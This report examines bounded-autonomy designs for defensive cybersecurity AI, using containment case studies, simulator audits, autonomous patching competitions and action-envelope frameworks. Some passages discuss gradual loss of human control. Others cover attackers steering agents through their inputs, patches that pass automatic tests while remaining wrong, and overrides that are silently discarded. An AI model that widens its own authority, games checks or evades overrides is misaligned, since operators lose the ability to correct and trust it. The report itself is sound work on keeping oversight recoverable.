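# Bounded-autonomy designs for defensive AI that keep human control recoverable

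## What it means to defend with AI and keep control recoverable

Defensive AI is software that detects attacks and acts, or proposes actions, to stop them. Suppose it detects that a server on a company's network has started to encrypt files on other machines. Ransomware attacks work this way, with criminals encrypting an organisation's data and then demanding payment for the key. The software can disconnect the server immediately, or it can alert a person and wait. Waiting lets the encryption continue, but disconnecting the server because of a false positive, meaning harmless activity mistaken for an attack, cuts off everyone who depends on it.

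Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) describes a manufacturer in this position. Attackers had taken over an administrator's account and with it the domain controller, the server that checks logins for the whole organisation. They created two spare administrator accounts and tried to run their ransomware on the controller. Microsoft's software blocked the account they were using, one of the spares and the machine they were working from. The attackers came back with the other spare and began encrypting devices across the network. The software then contained that account and the controller too. Containment cuts off a device, account or connection to stop an attack spreading, without deleting anything. Because many other machines need the domain controller, Microsoft had built a partial form for it, which blocks the attacker's routes and leaves the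 login service running.

Ransomware can encrypt hundreds or thousands of devices within minutes, so the decision window, the time in which a response can still prevent the harm, may well close before a person has read the alert. Microsoft reports that its software disrupts a ransomware attack in three minutes on average and acts only when it is more than 99.99% confident, though these are a vendor's figures for its own product. For software to respond that quickly, people have to decide beforehand what it may do alone. Bounded autonomy is the authority to act without case-by-case approval, within limits that people set in advance. It is difficult to ensure that the people who grant this authority can take it back.

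### The stages of a cyber defence

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidance on handling an attack. In plain terms, the work has five stages. Defenders detect that something is wrong, investigate what it is, contain it, remove the attacker (by deleting malware, disabling stolen accounts and closing the gap that let the attacker in) and restore the affected systems. In many organisations, a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors the organisation's systems, does this work.

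Automation has gone furthest in detection. A network produces far more events than people can read, so Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to let software filter them. Software also does part of the investigation by matching alerts from different sources. Containment practice is changing. The NIST guidance recommends that incident handlers be able to choose containment actions by hand, and it lists automatic containment, such as quarantining malware or moving an infected device to an isolated network, as something to consider. Removing the attacker and restoring the systems still depend heavily on people, and recovery often takes weeks or months. Microsoft describes automatic containment in its product for small businesses as a way to give the security team more time to finish dealing with the attack.

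An attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security operations center, shows how software and staff now divide the work. By Microsoft's account, a user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code. Two detectors fired at 09:23:20. The software took 102 seconds to combine the alerts and select a response, 14 more to start it and 12 to carry it out. By 09:25:28, it had cut every network connection on the device except the one to Microsoft's security service, without any action by an analyst. The isolation had a time limit, and staff could lift it by hand. They remained responsible for finding the root cause and cleaning up.

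This is fairly recent. A joint report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Alan Turing Institute describes an earlier period, when most AI was used for detection so that people could choose the response. It gives the example of the destructive program that Russia released on Ukrainian networks on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Engineers had analysed the program within hours, but it was still disabling computers at least a month later. The researchers found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. However, their demanding definition required a system to compose its own courses of action without direct human tasking, whereas the software at QNET ran a prepared playbook. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) stresses this difference between automation and autonomy, and adds that in many celebrated results people still guided the AI and vetted what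 it found.

Human control over such a system has three levels. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person supervises and can veto or halt it. With humans out of the loop, the machine handles the threat from start to finish. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) gives isolating malware and revoking access as examples. Even at this level, the framework keeps staff in the security operations center, with the most senior analysts hunting for intruders and overseeing the AI.

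"On the loop" is an imprecise description in practice. QNET's analysts were nominally supervising because they could release the device. But none of them intervened during the 128 seconds that mattered, and it is doubtful that any of them could have judged the case in that time. In effect, they could only reverse the decision afterward, which was useful because isolation is easy to lift.

### The delegation argument

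Handing containment to software looks sensible at QNET and at the manufacturer. The worry is about where a long run of such decisions leads. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Attacks get faster, so a defence that responds faster prevents more damage.
2. Once software can respond in seconds, the person who approves its actions is the slowest part of the defence.
3. Organisations therefore take people out of the approvals, in routine cases first and in harder ones later.
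4. People who no longer make these decisions lose practice at making them. Managers stop paying for the skill, and stop deferring to the staff who had it.
5. When someone next asks whether a person should decide, the person really would do worse, and that becomes a reason to delegate more.

The opening steps have decent support, within limits. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and its partners, an autonomous agent loses its speed advantage if it must wait for approval at every step. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an opinion piece for security managers, treats the delay for human validation as itself the weakness. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, suggests that fear of a rival delegating to AI may also drive an organisation to do the same. But plenty of cyber conflict is slow, because large files take time to copy and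 automated attackers may hold back to avoid detection. Lohn separates the tactical contest, which moves at network speed, from operational and strategic decisions, which do not. The case for removing people is therefore strong for containing a fast attack, but much weaker for a decision such as whether to rebuild a company's login system. Speed also doesn't guarantee a better defence. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), interacting automated systems may leave defenders less time to understand an incident before it spreads, and whether automation helps security depends on the abilities of both sides and on how the systems fit together.

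The later steps borrow from the more general thesis of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. The paper argues that these social systems serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI replaces that labour and thought, the second source of influence disappears and the first weakens as a result. This can happen without anyone intending it, because firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from other states. The paper also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which employers and workers have less reason to invest in a human skill once the task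 looks likely to be automated, so the skill starts to decline before automation arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss security at the level of the state. A government that depends on human police and soldiers cannot antagonise them too far, and they can refuse orders. Automation would weaken both checks. But Kulveit and colleagues do not make a case about network defence. Applying their argument to a SOC suggests that the analyst is the slow step, that her ability to contain an attack by hand will wither, and that she will lose her authority to overrule the software along with it. These claims need their own evidence. Other papers come closer to this application. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) counts gradual disempowerment among the risks of military AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) comes closer still, claiming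 that a nation would endanger itself if it tried to remove AI from its military, so its government would in effect have to keep relying on automated defences.

In one respect, the argument is weaker when applied to a single organisation than to a whole society. A company that has forgotten how to run its own defence can hire people who remember, or pay another firm to do it, while a society has nobody outside to hire. The difference shrinks if most companies buy the same few products and can no longer find people who have ever stopped an attack by hand. This would be anticipatory disinvestment again, across a whole profession.

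The human role may, however, move rather than shrink. In a promotional case study by Microsoft, the vendor, the chief information officer of QNET's parent group said that his team now spends its effort on root causes instead of racing against an active threat. The claim is plausible, and analysts with time to investigate may well come to understand their network better. But investigating root causes takes a different skill from deciding within two minutes whether to cut off a server, and QNET relies on the software for the first five minutes of a serious incident. How quickly people lose the skill of making such rapid decisions is an empirical question that cannot be settled by the delegation argument alone.

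### Three tests of recoverable control

Control over a defensive AI is recoverable if people can take it back in practice. To do so, they must be able to stop the system, undo its actions, and do its work themselves.

An off switch stops software from taking further action but doesn't undo what it has already done. Suppose the program from the opening example mistakes a nightly backup for ransomware and isolates forty machines before anyone notices. If an analyst turns it off, no more machines go offline, but those forty stay offline. Restoring them requires a record of what the software did and a way to reverse each action. Isolation can be reversed, but if the software had wiped the machines, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and its partners name as a risky action, turning it off would have been too late to help.

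Shutting off the software also stops the defence. If a real attack is under way elsewhere on the network, someone must find and contain it by hand. If nobody on the shift can do that, the sensible course is to turn the software back on despite its errors. An organisation that doesn't maintain these skills therefore eventually loses the practical ability to stop the system, even if its off switch works. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the same point about AI infrastructure in general, comparing it to the power grid, which a society can shut off only with immense harm to itself.

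Existing checklists tend to leave out whether staff could carry on without the system. The Georgetown and Turing researchers drew six requirements for trustworthy autonomous defence from interviews with experts. These include letting operators redirect or terminate the system and keeping logs for later review, which helps with undoing its actions, but none covers this. The researchers reasonably hope that autonomous agents will help fill a shortage of skilled people, and they cite a finding that half of British businesses lack basic cyber-security skills. A business without those skills could not do the work before it bought the software, so it has no earlier competence to recover. Its practical question is whether a contractor or public agency could take over in time.

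QNET's isolation meets these standards fairly well. Staff can lift it, it expires without their action, and Microsoft describes it as the same action an analyst would trigger by hand. But a successful isolation gives no evidence about whether an analyst would still judge correctly when to isolate after years of leaving that decision to the software.

Of the three tests, most designs for recoverable control help with stopping the machine, fewer with undoing its actions, and fewest with keeping people able to do its work. An action envelope is the set of actions, targets and conditions approved in advance for the machine, which halts at the edge of the envelope without anyone having to intervene. Restricting automatic action to steps that permit rollback, a return to the previous state, lets people undo what the machine did. A rate limit caps how many actions the system may take in a given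 time, and staged release applies a change to a small group of machines before the rest. Both give people a chance to stop an error and leave them less to undo. Escalation stops the machine by referring a decision to a person, which also keeps people doing some of the work. A tripwire automatically suspends or reduces the machine's authority when a preset condition occurs, putting the system into a restricted safe state. A sunset clause ends that authority on a fixed date unless people renew it. Only the manual drill, a scheduled exercise in which people do the machine's work without it, directly tests whether they still can.

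Kulveit and colleagues think that limits on AI influence will serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people give up by keeping a limit, the stronger the incentive to get round it. For a defender, that value is defensive effectiveness, meaning the attack damage a defence prevents minus the damage its own wrong actions cause.

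## How well automated defenders perform, and how to measure the cost of a limit

A limit on defensive AI can raise or lower defensive effectiveness, depending on whether it prevents more damage from mistaken actions than it allows attackers to do. An organisation can compare the two by adding up what it loses in a month:

> Monthly loss = attacks × harm at the response time + harmless events × false-positive rate × harm of a wrong action

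The first product is the damage attackers do, which grows until the defence responds. This includes attacks the software misses, where the response may take perhaps weeks. The second product is the damage the defence does to its own organisation. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events on which the software acts. Defensive effectiveness is the damage the attacks would have done with no defence, minus the whole sum.

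A limit changes the response time, the false-positive rate or the harm done by a wrong action. Requiring a person's approval slows the response but reduces false positives. Allowing the software to isolate machines but never to wipe them makes each mistake less harmful.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company faces two attacks a month, and each costs $5,000 per minute until the defence responds. The network also produces 10,000 harmless events a month that look suspicious. Acting alone, the software responds at once and wrongly isolates a machine in 0.1% of those events, or ten times a month. If an analyst must approve each isolation, she takes 20 minutes per decision and lets one of the ten mistakes through.

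| Monthly cost | Software acts alone | Analyst approves |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in stopping two attacks | $0 | $200,000 |
| Wrong isolations, at $2,000 each | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| **Total if a mistake costs $2,000** | **$20,000** | **$202,000** |
| Wrong isolations, at $30,000 each | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| **Total if a mistake costs $30,000** | **$300,000** | **$230,000** |

Preventing nine wrong isolations saves $18,000 if each would have cost $2,000, as it might for an office laptop, and $270,000 if each would have cost $30,000, as it might for a server that takes customers' orders. With these numbers, requiring approval saves money overall only if each mistake would cost more than about $22,200. The longest an approval can take before it costs more than it saves is 27 minutes for the order server and less than two minutes for the laptop.

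Real attacks don't do the same amount of damage every minute. If ransomware needs 10 minutes to encrypt a network, containment that waits 20 minutes for approval is no better than no containment, while a two-minute wait might save most of the machines.

The number of harmless events also matters more than it first appears. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, cite a four-year study of security operations centres in which analysts received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, with only 0.01% of them linked to true attacks. At the lower figure, that is two or three real alerts a day. Software that acted on just one in 10,000 of the harmless alerts would make about as many wrong actions as right ones, even if it caught every attack. (Microsoft's 99.99% confidence threshold measures something else, namely how sure the software is in the cases where it does act.)

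The formula covers a single month, so it leaves out how a limit affects people's ability to take back control later. An approval step that loses $20,000 a month by this formula might still be worth having if it keeps analysts in practice. The formula doesn't measure the value of that practice, but managers can use it to calculate how much they are paying for it.

### Machines that repair software without people

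To fill in the formula, a defender needs to know how well the software performs when nobody limits it. The longest record of machines working alone comes from two competitions run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Both were about finding and repairing software flaws, which is slower work than containing an attack in progress.

DARPA (2016) called the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. The winning system, Mayhem, became the first machine invited to the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the system that won a later competition, notes that the 2016 machines worked on simplified programs and a contrived computer architecture.

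The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested systems that find and patch flaws in real open-source software. In *SoK* (2026), Zhang, Park and colleagues reconstructed the final from the organisers' database and the teams' code. Seven systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help, each with up to $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them, or 86%, and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at about $152 per task.

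The patch rate is often reported with the wrong denominator. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites the competition as evidence that automation helps and reports that the systems patched 68% of the flaws they found. The systems patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 they found. The error goes back to a sentence on DARPA's page that the editor's note at the foot of the same page contradicts. The figures first announced confirm that the rate is a share of planted flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reported the same 43 patches as 61%, which is their share of the 70 planted flaws DARPA had originally counted.

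The totals also pool seven systems, so an organisation that ran only one of them should expect less. The shortfall depends partly on how many of its patches are wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of correct patches ranged from 23% to 100% across teams. The two lowest rates came mostly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges, and the team with the perfect score probably filtered its patches strictly before submitting them. Two of the stronger teams still got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

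Automatic tests do not catch all of these errors. Zhang and colleagues ran two simpler repair agents on the same flaws and had experts read the results. Claude Code, a general coding agent, produced a patch that passed every automatic check but was still wrong in 20 of 53 cases. The other agent did so in 26 of 57. One such patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours at their edges. Others stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of iterations but left the underlying fault in place.

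The competition could be lenient about this because nobody depended on the patched programs. A system that was right only half the time on a challenge lost about 6% of its points there. Even so, the penalty took 16.3 points from the team Theori and moved it from second place to third. In the formula's terms, the organisers had set a low penalty for a wrong action. The penalty would be much higher for a hospital that installed patches automatically, and the ranking of the seven systems might well change as a result.

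Reliability mattered more than accuracy. Three of the seven systems had severe stability failures during the run. A single large program whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space probably triggered two of these failures. A third system stopped when its central scheduler ran out of memory. Even the winner failed on one group of Java challenges while still signalling that it was running, so a monitor that checks only whether the software is running would have missed the failure. An organisation that relies on software to respond in seconds has to count such outages in its response time.

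These systems used language models from mid-2025, so the figures probably understate what a current system could find and repair. The figures provide little evidence about how well a system decides whether to isolate a server during an attack. Researchers have mostly used simulators to study that decision.

### Defenders trained in simulation

Automated defenders are usually trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The trials take place in simulated networks because an untrained defender can't be allowed to practise on a live intrusion. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) say they know of no defender in production that learned its responses this way. Companies that automate their responses use prepared playbooks instead.

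Britain's Ministry of Defence funded one of the larger efforts, the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme. The goal was what Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* calls "Full Auto" cyber defence, for military platforms with no specialists on board. Frazer-Nash, the consultancy that led the work on defensive agents, reports more than 100 commissioned tasks and over £20 million of research in the four years to March 2025.

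One early test in the programme compared a learned defender with two baselines during a simple denial-of-service attack, which overloads a service so that its users can't reach it. One baseline chose actions at random, and the other followed rules written with an expert who had more than ten years' experience. The learned defender beat the random baseline every time and the expert's rules in about half of the cases. In another project, several learned agents protected a simulated ship's control system, including its propulsion, by containing, cleaning and restoring infected machines. They won more than 95% of the time even when they could see only three-quarters of the alerts. But by 2024 the programme's trained agents had not successfully defended a network larger than about twenty machines, and real networks can have thousands.

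The programme then moved towards real equipment. Frazer-Nash describes work to deploy agents on a close copy of a Royal Navy ship-management system, and first field trials on a drone, in which the agent's responses worked with the drone's systems. This suggests the agents can work outside a simulator, though the newsletter gives no figures for attacks stopped or services wrongly interrupted. Researchers studying how people would supervise the agents had interviewed military users and built early prototypes, but the programme offers no measurement of how supervision affects the agents' performance.

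The most widely used simulator is CybORG, in which a software attacker and a software defender fight over a small network. Researchers use it to compare defenders in a series of contests called the CAGE challenges. A defender starts at zero and loses points as things go wrong. In the first contest, the defender lost ten points for every step in which the attacker held the most important server. The winner, described in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), lost an average of between 2.7 and 8.1 points per game against active attackers, so on average it kept the server safe. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that the second contest included simulated users whose ordinary work set off false alarms. To score a perfect zero, the defender had to keep the attacker out entirely and never use Restore, which rebuilds a machine from a clean copy.

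The fourth contest, CAGE 4, uses a larger network with a team of defending agents. Rice and colleagues reran its two standard defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. KEEP lost about 191 points per game and H-MARL about 131, close to the published figures, while a defender that does nothing loses about 6,593. When Rice and colleagues substituted an attacker that concentrates on doing damage, both defenders lost about six times as much. The number of attacks in the formula therefore does not capture large differences between them.

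The same audit shows how much these results depend on the penalty for a mistake. CAGE 4 deducts one point for every Restore, whether or not an attacker was on the machine. KEEP orders about 77 Restores per game, which account for 41% of its total loss. Fewer than half of them are correct by its developers' own criterion. Those errors are tolerable at one point each, but if the penalty were ten points and KEEP behaved as before, its loss in the audit's main test would rise from 187 points to about 884. If its developers retrained it with the larger penalty, it would presumably use Restore more selectively, but it might also let more attackers stay.

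A simulator can test whether a defender stops a scripted attacker, but its designers choose how much harm a wrong action does and how often harmless activity looks suspicious. CAGE 4 gives every Restore the same penalty, although rebuilding a login server in working hours is far more disruptive than rebuilding a spare laptop. Its scores are also in steps and points, which nobody can convert into the minutes and money that a manager needs for the formula.

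### A commercial product under repeated attack

Prinos and Brush came closer to ordinary practice by testing with Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial product that detects and blocks attacks on an organisation's computers. They work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the automated attack tool they used. Their laboratory network had eight machines on Microsoft's cloud. A language model defended the network by choosing which of the product's blocking rules to switch on.

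Each trial was a loop. The attack tool attacked the network, and the experiment matched the tool's log against Microsoft's record of what the product had detected and blocked. The language model read the results and proposed new rules. After the rules took effect, the tool attacked again. Prinos and Brush ran four pairs of trials. In each pair, one trial used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other used a smaller security model from Cisco, and both started from the same baseline attack. There were 20 attacks in all, four baselines and 16 after changes to the rules.

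The language model had a budget of 0.66 per round for changing rules. Switching a rule straight from off to blocking used 0.33, and switching it from logging events to blocking used 0.20, because Microsoft advises customers to watch a rule for 30 days before letting it block. Turning a blocking rule off again used only 0.02. The model could therefore introduce two or three rules in a round but withdraw them almost freely. A separate program rejected proposals that exceeded the budget, named rules that did not exist, or would, by its calculation, help the attacker.

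In the baseline attacks, the product detected 96% to 100% of the matched events and prevented at most 3.2%. Adding the language models made little visible difference. Rules that Claude switched on produced 1.8% of the blocks recorded in its trials, and the Cisco model's rules produced 0.7% in its trials. Microsoft's own automation, which the experimenters had left at its default setting of full automation, produced the rest. In one trial, Claude's rules produced five blocks and the automation only two, because the automation did little that day.

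One of the most frequently chosen rules was meant to stop the theft of passwords from a computer's memory. It fired 55 times, while the attack tool attempted such theft 370 times. Most of those firings were on ordinary Windows processes. The paper gives the share for the most common of these processes as 69% in one place and 89% in another. The count of 55 may understate how often the rule blocked the attacker, because Microsoft's log records each process at most once an hour, so several blocks could appear as one event.

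These blocks on ordinary processes look like false positives, but the experiment could not measure how much they would disrupt people's work. Nobody was working on the laboratory's machines, so there were no lost files or missed deliveries to count, and the second half of the formula was missing. When a language model is rewarded for stopping the attack tool in such a setting, little besides the budget its designers set discourages rules that would bring an office to a halt.

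Microsoft's automation also changed its behaviour during the nine-day experiment. Two baseline attacks, run two days apart with the same settings and none of the optional rules on, produced 111 and 991 blocking events. The automation also began to record new kinds of block. Part of the variation came from old alerts, which made the automation treat the machines as already at risk.

Prinos and Brush began clearing old alerts between runs after the second of the four pairs, but they acknowledge that some drift remained. If a customer agrees to full automation, the system may therefore do far more or far less a few days later, even if the customer hasn't changed any settings.

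None of the trials removed the budget or switched off Microsoft's automation, so the experiment can't show how many attacks got through because of the budget, or how much damage the automation prevented.

### The missing comparison

The direct way to measure how much a limit weakens a defender is to run the same defender against the same attacks with and without the limit. We found no published experiment that does this for a human approval step or a restricted list of actions, either in CybORG or with a commercial product, but one may exist.

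The closest tests to a measurement of the cost of asking permission are by Rice and colleagues, who ran KEEP and H-MARL with and without a supervisor. The supervisor was a scripted rule that could see exactly which machines the attacker held, which no human analyst can do, and ordered a Restore on them. Because it added its own actions without blocking the defender's, the tests measure the value of expert help, not the cost of asking permission.

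They did expose a serious problem with overrides. If an agent is still busy with an earlier action, CAGE 4 discards any new order without an error message, but still applies the penalty for a discarded Restore. Against the more damaging attacker, only 60.5% of the supervisor's orders to KEEP and 35.8% of those to H-MARL took effect. When the supervisor waited for each agent to become idle, about 99% took effect.

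The timing of the supervisor's orders changed the apparent value of supervision. Against the ordinary attacker, H-MARL did 24.3 points worse with the supervisor than without it when orders went out immediately. When the supervisor waited, H-MARL did 3.3 points better with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Against the more damaging attacker, waiting raised the gain from supervision from 98.5 points to 414.8. A researcher who hadn't noticed the discarded orders could have concluded that supervision was harmful or nearly useless. In a live product, the same fault would be dangerous because an analyst would believe she had overruled the software when it had discarded her order.

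Chance also makes the effect of a limit hard to measure. Two identical copies of KEEP scored as much as 14.9 points apart on the same 100 simulated scenarios because the defender chooses partly at random. One run with an approval step and one without could differ by that much even if approval had no effect, so an experimenter would have to repeat both many times.

Researchers could readily run such an experiment by taking one trained defender and either delaying its Restores by a fixed number of steps, to imitate approval, or forbidding it to rebuild servers at all. They would need to try several penalties for a wrong action, since the worked example shows that the size of the penalty can reverse the conclusion. They should also retrain the defender under each limit, because a defender trained with a delay may learn to ask earlier. The simulator would still lack a realistic human supervisor,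 who tires, misreads alerts and sometimes approves whatever the software proposes.

Organisations that already use automatic containment have some of the missing data in their records. They can look up how long approvals take, how many isolations staff later reversed, and how long the affected people were unable to work. With those figures, they could estimate whether their mistakes cost closer to the $2,000 laptop case or the $30,000 server case.

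## Setting in advance what the machine may do alone

A company that knows how much harm a defensive AI's mistakes would do can give it different authority over different machines. It might let the software isolate an office laptop at any hour, require an analyst's approval for the server that takes customers' orders, and forbid it to wipe anything. Together these rules form an action envelope. People still decide what may happen to the order server, but they do so before an attack, when they have time to ask who depends on it.

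In Ghanem's version, an accountable person defines which actions the software may take and within what bounds. The software takes any permitted action immediately, and staff audit a sample of these actions later. Any other action waits for approval, and if it can't wait, the software may not take it. Some attacks will therefore succeed that software with wider authority would have stopped.

### What people have to decide beforehand

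*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a policy paper from Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, says an envelope should specify which actions the software may take and which equipment it must not alter except under emergency authority. The envelope should also limit how long an action may last unless a person renews it, and provide a fallback for when sensors fail or the software's confidence drops.

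In their example, someone is sending malicious commands to an electricity substation's protection relays, the devices that disconnect faulty equipment. The software may isolate part of the network within milliseconds, reroute control traffic or block outside addresses. It needs a person's authorisation to change the relays' logic. The example is invented, so it doesn't show how well such an envelope works.

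The paper proposes four principles. The software must act within an envelope. It must refer a decision to a person, or drop to reduced authority, when it crosses a limit on elapsed time, confidence, risk or effects on outsiders. It must keep records that an independent party can audit. Neighbouring operators must agree in advance how to warn each other, because isolating part of one country's grid can disrupt the grid next door before anyone has time to call.

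Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, insists that people set the agent's bounds in advance and that the agent never set them while it runs. An attacker can steer an agent through the documents and logs it reads, so an agent able to change its own limits might change them to the attacker's advantage. Dykstra would let a defensive agent contain a threat temporarily but require an operator to confirm any lasting change to firewall or login policy.

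For the same reason, it makes sense to keep the check in ordinary code outside the AI model. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) describes a language model surrounded by fixed rules, and notes that people can inspect such rules and test them exactly at their thresholds. A rule can protect listed addresses from any block, or require approval before the software contains a medium-risk threat. The paper also advises recording the approval separately from the result, because a firewall error can stop an approved block from taking effect. Without a separate record of the result, a failed order can go unnoticed, as with the orders that CAGE 4 silently discarded.

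*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines an envelope formally, for AI agents in general. An action belongs inside it if the action passes four tests, covering the meaning of the instructions, the evidence, the procedure and the institution's permission. Inside the envelope the agent acts, at the boundary it asks, and outside it the agent escalates or does nothing. Since software often can't be certain that an action passes, the definition has a second version based on probability:

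> Act alone only if the probability that all four tests pass is at least α(severity of the action)

The threshold α never falls as severity rises. An organisation might demand 90% confidence before the software blocks an address for ten minutes and 99.9% before it isolates a login server. (Those two figures are only an illustration.)

### Which actions belong inside

To decide how much freedom each action deserves, Ghanem uses five levels of autonomy.

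| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Supplies information at most | Perform the action |
| L1, advisory | Proposes an action | Decide and act |
| L2, approved | Prepares an action and executes it after approval | Approve each action |
| L3, bounded | Acts alone inside the envelope | Supervise, veto and audit a sample |
| L4, full | Acts alone | Hear about it afterwards, or not at all |

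L2 keeps a human in the loop, while L3 puts a human on the loop. In Ghanem's view, most disputes about human oversight are about which of these arrangements people mean.

Five criteria set the highest level of autonomy an action may have: how much harm it would do if wrong, how quickly people can undo it, how urgent it is, whether anything independent of the model can verify the decision, and how far an attacker can influence the model's inputs. Ghanem gives reversibility the most weight.

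He measures urgency by dividing the decision window by the time a competent person needs for a review, so an attack that leaves two minutes for a 20-minute review scores only 0.1. Yet he describes such an action as high in time-criticality. The rule makes sense if "high" means the window is shorter than the review. Nobody can then approve the action in time, so the organisation must either let the machine act alone or not automate the action.

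Suppose an outside computer is trying thousands of stolen passwords on a company's login page. The attempts may succeed within minutes, and a block that expires automatically is easy to undo, so Ghanem would let the software block the address on its own, at L3. He would also cap the number of blocks and have staff check a sample.

Isolating a production host (a machine that runs a live service) is harder to decide. Ghanem allows L3 if the organisation has tested automatic restoration, and L2 if it hasn't. But a reversible mistake can still be expensive, so passing the reversibility test doesn't by itself make L3 the cheaper choice. For the order server, requiring approval saved money overall. Ghanem's levels are maximums, so a company can set a lower one.

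Retraining a detector on newly collected data is rarely a matter of minutes, and an attacker who can influence the data may train the detector to ignore the next attack. Ghanem therefore has the accountable owner decide whether to retrain. A person then approves the work at L2, and an independent party tests the new detector on data held back from training.

The rule can assign the same action to two different levels. If nothing independent can verify a decision and an attacker can influence the model's inputs, Ghanem limits the machine to giving advice, at L1. Isolating a host often meets both conditions, because the software infers an infection from activity that the attacker partly controls. But isolation may also be urgent and reversible, which points to L3. Ghanem's examples put it at L3, so he seems to give urgency and reversibility priority, but he never says so. He reports no experiment.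 He also leaves each organisation to define "high" and "low", so two companies could follow the same rule and give their software very different powers.

### A domain borrowed from self-driving cars

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, start from the operational design domain, a term from the regulation of self-driving cars. It means the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as a dry motorway in daylight. Their version for cyber defence has four parts:

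> Authorised domain ⊆ assets × times × data × responses

The right-hand side is every possible combination of one asset, one time, one kind of data and one response. The symbol ⊆ means that the authorised domain is a selection from those combinations. The paper's example, for a company's SOC, looks like this in simplified form:

| Part | Authorised | Forbidden or in need of special approval |
|---|---|---|
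| Assets | Test machines and sandboxed accounts | Live-system permissions and customer-facing services |
| Times | Supervised normal operation and approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration and deployment |
| Data | Public and internal | Sensitive personal data and trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the whole organisation |

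On a normal working day, the software may isolate a test machine that holds internal data. During a planned migration, the same isolation falls outside the domain, so the software may only propose it.

Kang and colleagues also allow exceptions, because they don't want the domain to become a static checklist. A strong sign of ransomware, combined with a fresh attestation (recent proof that a system is in a trusted state), may temporarily allow the software to isolate a production machine. This helps if the attack is real, but if the alarm is false, it widens the software's authority over exactly the machines where a mistake does the most harm. Dykstra's principle that the software's authority should shrink as its evidence gets weaker is a useful check on such exceptions.

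The software is always in one of four control states:

- **Advisory (s0):** the agent proposes and a person decides.
- **Reversible automated (s1):** the agent acts, and staff can undo the action within a set time.
- **High-impact automated (s2):** the agent takes a serious action that people authorised beforehand, and they must review it afterwards.
- **Halt (s3):** people have suspended the agent and cut its authority to a minimum.

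For each state, Kang and colleagues define an intervention probability, the chance that a qualified person overrides the agent within a set time limit. They would estimate it from records of how quickly staff acknowledge alerts, whether the override channel works and who is on call. These records can show that somebody was able to step in, but not that they would have judged the case correctly.

After an incident, three questions feed into an accountability score, L. Was the action outside the domain? Could a person have intervened? And did the organisation break any condition of what the paper calls a safe harbour? The safe harbour is a list of seven precautions, among them a written domain, independent testing, logs that the agent can't alter and rehearsals of the override. It gives no legal immunity. The score is:

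> L = α × (1 if the action was outside the domain, otherwise 0) + β × (1 − intervention probability) + γ × (1 if the organisation broke a safe-harbour condition, otherwise 0)

Policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. Suppose all three are 1, the agent acts outside its domain, the intervention probability is 0.9, and the organisation has met every safe-harbour condition. Then L = 1 + (1 − 0.9) + 0 = 1.1. If the same action had been inside the domain, L would be 0.1.

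With equal weights, an authorised action that nobody could have stopped scores 1, almost as much as the closely supervised breach. A regulator who thinks the breach is much worse would have to raise α. L does not measure harm, so wrongly isolating a spare laptop can score the same as wrongly isolating a hospital's login server. L indicates how much accountability falls on the organisation that deployed the agent, and investigators use other evidence to divide the rest among vendors and service providers.

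### A migration that looks like ransomware

Kang and colleagues apply the framework to two invented failures. In one, an agent detects mass file renaming, which is typical of ransomware, on a critical application server. The agent isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes a service principal, an account that a program uses to log in to other systems. But the renaming is part of an approved bulk migration, and the agent has taken a customer-facing service offline.

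Under the framework's audit, the action falls outside the domain because the organisation's declared domain did not include the migration window, but this finding comes too late to help. When the false alarm occurred, the agent had no record of a migration, so the action would have passed a check of the time. The example domain in the table would have given some protection, because it requires two people to approve isolating a customer-facing service. However, the exception for ransomware might have removed that protection, since mass renaming looks like a strong sign of ransomware and an uninfected server could well have had a fresh attestation.

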